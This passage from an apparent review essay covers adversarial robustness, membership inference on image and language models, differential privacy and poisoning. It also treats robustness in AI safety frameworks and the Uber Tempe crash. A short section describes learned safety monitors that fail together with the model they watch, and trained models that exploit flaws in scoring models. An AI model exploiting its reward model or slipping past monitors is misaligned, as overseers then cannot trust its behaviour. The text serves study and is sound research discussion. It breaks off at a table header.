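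The learned weights can put too little weight in the true direction or some weight in irrelevant directions, and an attacker can exploit only the second error. A penalty on large weights increases the error in the true direction but shrinks the irrelevant weights. With twice as many features as examples and ε = 0.4, the paper's formula gives an ordinary loss of 0.500 and a robust loss of 0.766 for the perfect fit with the smallest weights. A moderate penalty raises the ordinary loss to 0.517 but lowers the robust loss to 0.746. This trade-off occurs even though the data contain no noise.

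### Whether scale has removed the trade-off

Robust models still lose accuracy on ordinary data, though recent results show some progress. If data and model size were the main obstacles, the much larger models of recent years should have reduced this loss. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 78.8% accurate on ordinary data, against 93.6% for the best ordinary model he uses as a reference. Part of this difference comes from network design, but he still found a substantial loss when he compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

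*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports more optimistic results, with the success rate of attacks falling by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, largely regardless of how developers trained the model. But this rate is an average over random changes, masks that cover parts of the picture, and collections such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these involves searching for the worst small change to a particular image, so the result is weak evidence about robust accuracy. Bartoldson's scaling study did measure robust accuracy, and it predicted a ceiling even with unlimited data.

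Developers can also let a model use more computation on each input after training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can improve results on ordinary inputs without improving them under attack. The extra computation helped against attacks when training had already prepared the model to apply security instructions to unusual inputs. The paper also notes that adversarial training can reduce performance on other data. Scale has made it possible to improve accuracy both on ordinary inputs and under attack, but a developer who wants the best ordinary accuracy still has a reason to avoid adversarial training.

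### Whether resistance to attack helps under natural change

A developer might accept lower accuracy at the first clinic if adversarial training prepared the model for the second. In 2019 Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that resistance to attack and resistance to noise are closely linked. If the boundary between two labels is flat, as in the reasoning behind randomised smoothing, and a network mislabels 1% of an image's noisy copies, the boundary is 2.33σ from the image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. The noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55σ, so an attacker needs a change only one twenty-fourth as long. Moving the boundary further away also reduces the error on noisy images, so the two kinds of robustness should improve together.

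In the group's experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. In Taori's comparison, robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated with robustness to new photographs, which also suggests that adversarial training helps more with noise than with changes to the data in general.

Distributionally robust optimisation connects attack and natural change formally. It chooses the parameters θ that solve

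min over θ of [ max over *Q* of E_*Q*[ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*)] ],

where *Q* ranges over all sources of data within a chosen neighbourhood of the training source, and E_*Q* is the average over examples from *Q*. Suppose that the neighbourhood contains every source that one can obtain by changing each pixel of each photograph by at most ε, while keeping the labels. The worst such source replaces every photograph by its worst permitted version, so this is exactly the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. Donhauser and colleagues use a similar argument to show that, in their setting, resistance to attacks implies resistance to small shifts in the average input.

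This gives the second clinic a narrow guarantee. If its camera adds at most 5/255 to the red value of each pixel and nothing else changes, the accuracy there cannot be lower than the robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255. The guarantee does not cover a camera that adds 20/255, which exceeds that limit, or a change in how doctors label moles.

The neighbourhood can also be chosen to suit other shifts. If a developer knows which hospital or group of patients each example came from, the neighbourhood can contain every mixture of these groups, and the method then minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. In 2019 Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that this helped large networks little when they fitted every training example, because the loss was then close to zero for all groups. The method helped when combined with strong regularisation or early stopping. As with robust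 overfitting, a perfect fit harmed worst-case performance much more than average performance.

Beyond the small input changes it guards against, adversarial training can make a model more dependent on shortcuts. In 2022 Mazda Moayeri, Kiarash Banihashem and Soheil Feizi compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five image collections, and found that the robust ones relied more on the background. They also analysed linear models that used both features of the object and features that accompany it. Adversarial training increased reliance on the accompanying features when the attacks were limited in Euclidean length, but when the change to each feature was limited separately, it did so only if the accompanying features were larger in scale than the object's.

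Tsipras and colleagues' example shows how this can happen. Suppose the strong feature is a ruler beside the mole, which matches the diagnosis 95% of the time at the first clinic but only half the time at the second. The weak features are faint textures of the mole that mean the same at both clinics. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on the textures and is more than 99% accurate at both clinics. An adversarially trained model relies on the ruler, because an attacker cannot erase it with small changes, and is 95% accurate at the first clinic and 50% accurate at the second.

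This weakens the idea that resistance to attack and resistance to changed conditions both come from relying on what causes the label. Adversarial training favours features that are hard to alter within the attacker's limit, and a conspicuous ruler in a photo can be as hard to alter as a diseased mole.

### Experiments that would settle the disputes

Computer-generated images would help separate an unavoidable trade-off from a failure of training. Researchers would know exactly how the images were generated, so they could calculate the best possible ordinary and robust accuracy and see how far each method falls short. For real photographs, they would have to train matched networks, with and without attacks, on ever larger collections, and make the networks larger too. Schmidt and colleagues' explanation predicts that the difference in ordinary accuracy between the matched networks will shrink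 towards zero. If it levels off well above zero, Tsipras and colleagues' explanation becomes more likely.

The share of the accuracy loss that comes from fragile features depends on how many adversarial examples use them. Researchers could sort successful attacks by whether a new network can learn from the altered images. If most attacks exploited blind spots instead of fragile features, better training could remove most of the vulnerability with little loss of accuracy.

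Researchers could test Bubeck and Sellke's law by deliberately mislabelling a known share of the training data, training networks of several sizes, and tracking robust accuracy as each network begins to fit the wrong labels. If the law explains why small networks are fragile, their disadvantage should grow when this fitting begins and largely disappear if training stops beforehand. To study robust overfitting, researchers could compare repeated training on the same images with an equally long run in which every image is new. If robust test error rises only with repeated images, that would confirm that the cause is overfitting, while a rise in both runs would point to a fault in the training procedure.

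Whether adversarial training helps at a new hospital probably depends on the shortcut, so a useful experiment would vary it. Researchers could add rulers of different sizes and contrasts to photographs of moles, control how often the rulers match the diagnosis, train models with several attack limits, and test them on photographs without rulers. If Moayeri's group is right, stronger adversarial training should reduce test accuracy when the training rulers are conspicuous, and have less effect when they are faint enough for the permitted changes to hide them.

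## Whether less overfitting or more resistance to attack protects privacy

Differential privacy protects the patient whose photograph was among the clinic's original 1,000, but it makes the program somewhat less accurate. The clinic could avoid that loss of accuracy if correcting the program's overfitting, or training it to withstand tampered photographs, also hid her record.

### An attack that works exactly as well as the model overfits

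The simplest kind of membership inference needs only the program's label and the correct diagnosis. The outsider guesses "member" whenever the program is right. If a program is right about all its training photographs and 80% of new ones, he identifies 100% of the members but also mistakes 80% of the non-members for members. The difference between these rates, 0.20, is the generalisation gap. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, call this difference the attacker's advantage. It is 0.10 for the clinic's program, which is right about 98% of training photographs and 88% of new ones.

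The same result has been proved for any loss between 0 and a maximum *B*. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability ℓ/*B*, where ℓ is the model's loss on the example. His average rate of "non-member" guesses is (test loss)/*B* for new examples and (training loss)/*B* for training examples, so his advantage is the test loss minus the training loss, divided by *B*. Any model that overfits therefore leaks some information about which examples were in its training set.

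An advantage of 0.10 is not much use by itself. Suppose the outsider tries the attack on 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, and flags 980 members and 7,920 non-members as members. Only 11% of the people he flags were in the training set, compared with 10% if he had flagged everyone.

A slightly better attack is to guess "member" when the loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues tested this on image networks with equal numbers of members and non-members, so blind guessing would have a precision of 50%. The attack's precision was 50.5% for handwritten digits, 69.4% for CIFAR-10 and 87.4% for CIFAR-100, and it found over 99% of the members in each case. Shokri's group did somewhat better with imitation models (more than 99% precision on CIFAR-100), but their attack requires training hundreds of these models, while Yeom's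 requires only one query to the target.

### Leaks from models that do not overfit

A small gap does not rule out a leak. Yeom and colleagues proved this by designing a training program that deliberately helps the attacker. For every training photograph, the program uses secret keys to generate some meaningless images with random labels, and trains the model on these as well. The attacker, who has the same keys, generates the images for the patient's photograph and checks whether the model gives them the assigned labels. With two possible labels and 20 images per photograph, a photograph that was not in the training set passes this check by chance about once in a million times. Ordinary photographs look nothing like the extra images, so the model's accuracy and its gap hardly change. In their experiments, deep networks had enough capacity to learn the extra images with little loss of accuracy.

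This takes a dishonest supplier of training software, but honest training can also leave a small gap while leaking private information. A program that labels all training and new photographs correctly has no gap in error, but the outsider can still exploit its greater confidence about the training photographs. That difference would appear as a gap in logarithmic loss. The gap is also an average over records, so it can be small even when the program depends heavily on one of them. For example, if the program's only training photograph of a mole on the sole of a foot has a memorisation value of 0.65 on Feldman's measure, it adds only 0.065 percentage points to a gap averaged over 1,000 photographs.

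Papers sometimes state this result backwards. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Yeom's paper for the claim that the gap limits the attacker's advantage. For the best possible attacker, the gap instead sets a minimum advantage, and the conspiring program shows that the actual advantage may be far larger.

### Language models that see each text once

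Large language models are a good test of how much this matters, because developers often train them on each text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion parameters on web text. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a text collection, so about half of the models had seen any given text. The attack then compared the target model's loss on that text with the losses of the reference models that had seen it and those that had not.

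When models were trained with one pass through the data and 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across models. The attacker therefore ranked a random training text above a random text the model had not been trained on at most 70% of the time. The largest model, with an AUC of 0.553, was among the least vulnerable, but larger models were more vulnerable when all were trained on the same amount of text.

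Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more effective. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Against a smaller model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its whole training set and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which is the same amount of training. This fits Yeom's account, in which leakage grows with overfitting.

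Earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. Hayes and colleagues explain that these papers used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. The attack could then succeed by detecting a text's date, much as the pneumonia model succeeded by detecting the hospital. In fairer comparisons, these attacks often do barely better than guessing.

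An attack that is weak on average can still be serious for particular people. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, even though the model had been trained on each text only once. Texts that came late in training, long texts and texts with unusual words were easier to identify. However, even for the most exposed of the 713, an attacker given the first 50 tokens would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of obtaining the next 50. A test only for reproduced passages, like the one Google ran on VaultGemma, would miss this kind of leak.

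Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, attribute the weak average to models' limited capacity. They measure memorisation by compression. If a reference model that captures the general patterns of the language needs 200 bits to encode a text, and the trained model needs only 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that text. To find the maximum, they trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Total memorisation stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached capacity, and as the data grew further they held less about individual texts and more about patterns that many texts share. Double descent began roughly when the data exceeded the model's capacity.

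Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. That is 0.002 bits per token, or about two bits for a page of 1,000 tokens. They therefore predict that most modern language models are trained on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on the average example.

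Other experiments have found capacities below 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels. These lower figures strengthen the conclusion about the average text. But a model need not divide its capacity evenly, and an address that appears on thirty web pages may take up far more than an equal share.

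### What differential privacy guarantees about overfitting

Differential privacy also limits overfitting. Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership attack on an ε-differentially private algorithm (with δ = 0) can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. When losses lie between 0 and 1, one attack has an advantage equal to the expected generalisation gap, so the gap cannot exceed e^ε − 1 either. This limit is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1 and 0.65 at ε = 0.5. Above about ε = 0.69 it exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible gap, so it adds no constraint.

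The definition of privacy also gives a more informative bound on test error. Replacing one training photograph with another multiplies the expected loss on the original by at most e^ε, and the original is then a photograph the program has not trained on. Expected test error is therefore at most e^ε times expected training error. The clinic's test error of 12% is 6 times its training error of 2%, so an algorithm with ε below ln 6, about 1.8, could not produce these errors on average. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, so a training error of 2% again guarantees nothing about test error.

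Most of the private models described earlier have ε between 2 and 8, where these theorems guarantee little or nothing. Yet Abadi's group found almost no gap between training and test accuracy in such models. Clipping and noise evidently limit overfitting more than the theorems guarantee, partly because they stop the network from fitting its training data closely. A small gap obtained this way can come with poor accuracy on both training and test data.

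### Adversarial training makes members easier to identify

If adversarial training made a network rely less on accidents of the training data, it should also make it harder to tell whether a patient's record was used in training. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that it usually makes this easier. They tested six defences, three of them with proofs of robustness, on images of faces, clothing and everyday objects. The provable defences were too demanding to run on the full CIFAR-10 set. The attacker received equal numbers of training and test images, and guessed that an image came from the training set if the network's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. In a new version of the attack, the attacker first altered each image to make the network misclassify it, then used the network's confidence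 on the altered image.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for Madry's form of adversarial training. The researchers measured each network's robust accuracy at the perturbation limit used in its training, except for the ordinary network, which they attacked at 8/255.

| Limit in training | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|---|
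| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 100.0% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

By Yeom's measure, the attacker's advantage was 0.15 for the ordinary network and 0.51 for the network trained at 8/255. The largest relative increase, by a factor of 4.5, occurred with one of the provable defences on the face images. Adversarial training also doubled the advantage on a dataset of smartphone motion readings, so the effect is not limited to images.

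Adversarial training makes the network fit a whole neighbourhood around each training image, which gives each image more influence over the network. Song and colleagues tested this by retraining the network without ten images at a time, for 60 images in total. Leaving out an image changed the network's confidence on it more with adversarial training than with ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks also resist alterations to training images much better than alterations to new ones. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the gap in robust accuracy between the two is 49.5 percentage points. Yeom's first attack, applied to altered images, guesses "member" whenever the network classifies the altered image correctly. Its advantage is therefore 0.495, nearly all of the 0.51 that Song and colleagues obtained.

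The provable defences were one clear exception on the clothing images, where they reduced the attacker's correct guesses to between 50.6% and 52.7%, from 57.1% for the ordinary network. These defences are so demanding that the networks could not fit the training set, and a network that has not fitted its training images reveals little about them. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by training on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a network can fit more easily. Correct guesses rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% with it, then fell as the researchers raised the limit and the fit worsened.

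Leakage therefore seems to follow the gap in robust accuracy rather than robustness itself. Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network treat original and altered images alike. On the clothing images, this raised robust accuracy on the test set from 68.1% to 78.7% and reduced correct guesses about membership from 64.5% to 51.5%. The network resisted attack better than an ordinary one and leaked less, but its accuracy on unaltered test images was 87.0%, compared with 92.2% for ordinary training. On the faces, the penalty reduced leakage, but the network still leaked much more than an ordinary one.

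Lowering all the program's stated confidences without changing its labels also made the threshold attack less successful, but it does not protect against an attacker who looks only at whether the label is right. Song and colleagues leave open whether future defences will conflict with privacy in the same way.

### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

Theorems about estimators seem to point the other way. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi and colleagues give general methods for turning robust estimators into private ones. The basic construction gives every possible answer a score, which is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change before the robust estimator returned that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to

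e^(−ε × score/2).

Changing one person's record changes each score by at most 1. This changes each weight and the sum of the weights by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

Robustness makes the result accurate. Suppose the clinic wants the median age of 1,001 patients, in whole years from 0 to 120, and moving the median by one year would take at least 50 changed records. At ε = 1, an answer one year off has at most e^(−25) times the weight of the true median, or about one 70-billionth. If the clinic wanted the mean of values with no upper or lower limit, answers far from the true mean would have about 60% of its weight, because changing one record could produce any of them.

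Differential privacy also protects against altered data. Changing *k* records changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε). If a procedure with ε = 0.1 gives a badly wrong answer once in a million runs on clean data, an opponent who replaces 50 records can raise this to at most e⁵ in a million, or about 0.015%. With 100 records the limit is 2.2%, and with many more it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

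These theorems do not contradict Song's experiments, because the theorems concern a different kind of attack. Their robust estimators withstand poisoning, in which an attacker changes training records. Differential privacy also concerns changes to training records, which helps explain why a robust estimator can be converted into a differentially private one, and vice versa. Adversarial training protects against changes to inputs after training, and the theorems do not imply that it also protects training records.

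A model can resist attack without protecting privacy. Suppose a program stores the clinic's 1,000 photographs, gives the stored diagnosis for any photograph within 8/255 of one of them, and answers "harmless" to everything else. No permitted change to a training photograph alters its answer. But any photograph it labels "suspicious" must be a stored one or a near copy, so it exposes the patients with the most reason to want privacy. Conversely, a developer could learn a linear model with a thousand small weights from millions of records under strong differential privacy, and an attacker could still flip its answers by changing each input value slightly.

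### Privacy noise applied to pixels

Differential privacy can nevertheless protect against altered inputs when it is applied to the inputs themselves. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. They add noise inside the network so that a limited change to the pixels can change the probability of any output by only a bounded factor. Ignoring δ, the average score of each label, on a scale from 0 to 1, then also changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

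If the noisy network gives "harmless" an average score of 0.8 and "suspicious" 0.2, and ε = 0.5 for the changes the threat model allows (so e^ε ≈ 1.65), an attacker cannot lower the first score below 0.8/e^ε ≈ 0.49 or raise the second above 0.2 × e^ε ≈ 0.33. The answer therefore stays "harmless". In general, such an attacker cannot change the winning label if its score is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other label. Randomised smoothing later used the same kind of noise to prove a tighter guarantee.

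This ε limits how much the program's answer depends on the pixels of the photograph it receives, not how much the program depends on the patient's record, so it gives her no protection. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting a training set. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), which seeks both guarantees at once, also notes that Lecuyer's method does not keep the training data private. Song and colleagues found that the method made membership inference more successful. A clinic offered a "differentially private" product would therefore have to ask whether the guarantee covers patients' records or only the pixels of each input image.

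### Privacy and poisoning when the data stay with their owners

Resistance to poisoning and protection of training data can conflict, even though the conversion theorems link them. The theorems assume that one trusted analyst sees all the records and adds noise at the end. In distributed learning, many clinics train a model together without pooling their photographs. Each clinic computes a gradient from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients. Some clinics may send false gradients. Whoever runs the server may also try to learn about the patients, so each clinic has to add noise to its gradient before sending it.

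That noise makes dishonest reports harder to detect. Suppose 100 clinics each report one number, honest reports have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the server discards anything more than three standard deviations from the centre. If ten of the clinics are dishonest, they can each report 13 and raise the average by 0.3. If every honest clinic adds privacy noise with a standard deviation of 10, the server has to accept reports up to about 40, and the same ten clinics can raise the average by 3. Without the attack, the noise would cause an error of only about 1.

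In 2023 Youssef Allouah and colleagues proved that a better filter cannot fully remove this problem. They derived a lower limit on the error of any algorithm that both withstands a given share of dishonest machines and keeps each honest machine's data private from everyone else, and they designed an algorithm that comes close to that limit. Part of the unavoidable error grows with both the share of dishonest machines and the strength of the privacy guarantee, so meeting the two requirements together adds more error than the sum of what each adds alone. They call this a trilemma between privacy, robustness and utility. It is less severe when each clinic has more data, because the clinic can then protect its patients with less noise.

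### Whether overfitting and memorisation explain the interactions

In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) looked for a common explanation of such side effects. They conjectured that a defence affects other risks because it increases, reduces or relies on overfitting or memorisation. They listed conditions that influence these two, such as the size of the training set, the number of parameters, and how many rare kinds of example the data contain. They sorted published findings by these conditions and used the scheme to predict two interactions that nobody had studied. Their experiments confirmed both predictions.

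Song's results fit the conjecture well. Leakage rose when the gap in robust accuracy rose, and it fell when regularisation reduced that gap or the network failed to fit its data. The conjecture also has implications for watermarks, which some developers add by training a model on a few odd images with labels they choose, so that they can later recognise a copy. A watermark of this kind works only if the model memorises those images, so differential privacy would probably weaken it.

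Other results fit less well. Yeom's conspiring program leaks without overfitting, so memorisation alone has to explain that case. In the trilemma, privacy harms robustness because noise makes dishonest reports harder to recognise, which involves neither overfitting nor memorisation. Hsu and colleagues describe another conflict, in collections of decision trees that are about equally accurate. A single small tree reveals little about its training data but is easy to fool. An owner with many different trees can switch to another when an attacker defeats the first, but each additional tree he discloses reveals more about the data. On a well-known dataset about criminal reoffending, more varied collections withstood attacks better and allowed a more accurate reconstruction of the data. The leak comes from the number of trees, even if no single tree overfits.

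The conjecture also risks being able to explain almost any result. Its two proposed causes are not independent, because Feldman's memorisation values average to the generalisation gap, and in a long list of conditions some will usually fit a known result. "Memorisation" also needs a fixed measure, because the texts Hayes and colleagues could best identify as training data were not ones they could extract.

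A proper test would vary overfitting, the supposed cause, while keeping the defence the same. Researchers could train networks adversarially with the same attack limit but different amounts of data, including extra unlabelled images, and stop some runs before robust overfitting sets in. They could then compare networks that have the same robust accuracy on test images but different gaps between training and test accuracy. If the conjecture is right, leakage should increase with the gap, and an adversarially trained network that memorises no more than an ordinary one should leak no more. If it still leaked more, adversarial training would have to expose its data in some other way.

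The comparison should also cover individual records. Researchers could train many networks with and without each image, as Feldman and Zhang did, to measure how much adversarial training raises the memorisation of each image. They could then run Hayes and colleagues' attack on the same images. The conjecture predicts that the images whose memorisation rises most will also become the easiest to identify. An average over the whole training set could hide a failure of this prediction, and it can also hide a leak of one patient's record.

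## The case for treating robustness as part of safety

Suppose the clinic tells patients that the program is safe to rely on because it misses fewer than one suspicious mole in 1,000. The evidence comes from tests, which cover only some of the conditions in which people will use the program. Researchers and lawmakers who treat robustness as part of safety reason that a safety claim holds outside the tested conditions only to the extent that the program's behaviour stays stable there.

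### From test results to a safety claim

Suppose the engineers test the program on 3,000 suspicious moles held back from training, and it misses none. If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, a result this good would occur only about 5% of the time, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The same result on training photographs would prove very little, because the program could have overfitted to them.

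The result applies to moles photographed under the tested conditions. Let *r* be the miss rate there, *q* the share of later moles photographed under other conditions, and *r*′ the miss rate on those. The overall miss rate is

(1 − *q*)*r* + *qr*′.

With *r* = 0.1% and *q* = 5%, the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%, because the tests put no limit on *r*′. If the engineers can show that the other conditions raise the miss rate by at most one percentage point, the overall rate is at most 0.15%. That extra premise is a claim of robustness, with a tolerance of one percentage point. If an attacker can alter every photograph, *q* is 1 and the limit rises to 1.1%, provided the premise holds for the worst alteration the attacker can make.

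The argument is sound, but not every system needs every kind of robustness. A clinic that never changes its camera and accepts no photographs from outsiders can keep *q* small. A program can also decline photographs unlike those it was tested on, as the Thai eye-screening system did with blurred ones, but this disadvantages the patients it turns away.

Privacy is a separate safety concern because a data leak harms the clinic's patients directly, however stable the program's diagnoses are. Anyone who counts a leak as a harm must account for it in any claim that the program is safe, whether or not they call it a failure of robustness.

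### Safeguards that are themselves learned

Developers often add a second model to monitor the first. Suppose a system produces a harmful output in 1% of cases and the monitor catches 99% of those. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the conditions that cause the harm, one harmful output in 10,000 cases gets through. But if the same unfamiliar conditions make both models fail, the figure could be as high as one in 100. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that learned safety checks may fail "silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data.

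Training can also exploit flaws in a safeguard without any human attacker. Some developers train one model to score behaviour as people would, then train a second model to earn high scores. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that this rewards the second model for finding any behaviour that the first wrongly scores highly, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. They concluded that learned scoring models need adversarial robustness and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

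It may not be possible to make such models robust enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will stay vulnerable. It favours work on alignment methods (ways of making systems pursue the goals people intend) that tolerate vulnerable components, because years of research on adversarial robustness had brought only modest progress. On this view, fragile models still threaten safety, but the system as a whole needs to be robust rather than each model in it.

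### Robustness in safety research agendas

Amodei and colleagues did much to bring robustness into AI safety with their 2016 paper. They defined an accident as a harmful result that a system's designer did not expect, and sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have set the wrong objective, may be unable to check the right one often enough, or may have set the right one for a system that then learned badly. They put distribution shift in the last group. For example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals could do a lot of damage in an office.

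"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a model under distribution shift should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second goal is hard to achieve because the usual methods rest on assumptions that engineers can't check. One common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the inputs have changed but the relationship between inputs and labels has not. Testing this takes correct labels from the new conditions, which are usually scarce. If the assumption is false, the estimate of the model's performance will be wrong, and engineers will have no warning.

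In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) distinguished robustness from other safety problems more sharply. They built small simulated worlds in which a program learns by collecting rewards, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. A problem is one of specification if the reward and the hidden function differ, and one of robustness if they are the same but the program still behaves badly. The researchers counted distribution shift, adversaries and dangerous exploration as robustness problems.

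In 2018 DeepMind researchers added a third category, assurance, which covers monitoring, understanding and controlling a system. The next year, the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, adopted the scheme. Its programme describes robustness as designing a system to withstand perturbations, and places privacy under assurance.

Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness as one of four safety problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and the wider setting in which people use AI. They used the term to cover both attacks and rare events. For example, a self-driving car has to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They suggested that training against worst-case attacks might also prepare models for rare events. Taori's comparison of image models gives reason to doubt that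 this benefit will follow automatically.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Categories like these are easier to apply to hypothetical robots than to real accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems to a real case each, to look for aspects that the definitions had missed. The death of Elaine Herzberg allows a similar check on robustness, because investigators had detailed records of what the software did.

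On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and press summaries of it give this sequence:

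1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It classified her as a vehicle.
2. It changed its classification several times but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.
3. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary.
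4. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.
5. By then, braking within the system's limits could not prevent the collision. In that situation the design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, not for hard braking to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

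The system limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car could have stopped from 45 miles per hour in about 42 metres, well under half the distance at which it first detected her.

Nobody had tampered with the car's inputs, and no personal data leaked. The system may have failed because of distribution shift, but it may equally have failed under the ordinary conditions of the route. We can't tell which without knowing how rarely jaywalkers appeared in the data from which the system learned. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which suggests changed conditions. However, Uber's operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course, and told investigators that they routinely met them during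 tests.

In Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the target was the predicted path and the modifier was the classification. Herzberg kept crossing the road, but each time the system reclassified her, it predicted a different path. The path prediction was therefore not robust to classification errors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which makes the prediction more robust even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

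This supports treating robustness as part of safety, but poor robustness only partly explains the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The policy centre CSET groups AI safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification, and leaves operator training outside the field, so an analysis limited to those three categories would omit what the NTSB considered the main cause.

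### Robustness in laws and standards

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One was "technical robustness and safety", which covered resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reliability. The group listed privacy under a separate requirement.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or law enforcement, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack throughout their life. Under robustness, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve. Systems that go on learning after their release must also have measures against feedback loops, where biased outputs can become training data. The Act covers adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality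 under cybersecurity. It links robustness to safety in its preamble, on the grounds that failures of resilience could affect safety or fundamental rights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the terms further in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which places robustness under "valid and reliable" and lists safety separately. But NIST also makes safety part of robustness, because it expects a robust system to minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. Its definition of a safe system, taken from an international standard, applies only "under defined conditions". A system can therefore meet that definition and still become dangerous when conditions change, which robustness is meant to prevent.

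International standards also differ in how they define robustness. The technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted requires stable performance under any circumstances, while NIST's chosen definition requires it under a variety of circumstances. Tamponi and colleagues note that another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists the threats a system may face as unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. That list combines attacks, which the AI Act puts under cybersecurity, with the invalid inputs covered by the old software definition.

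The table compares these classifications and also includes *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools).

| Source | Robustness and safety | Attacks or security | Privacy |
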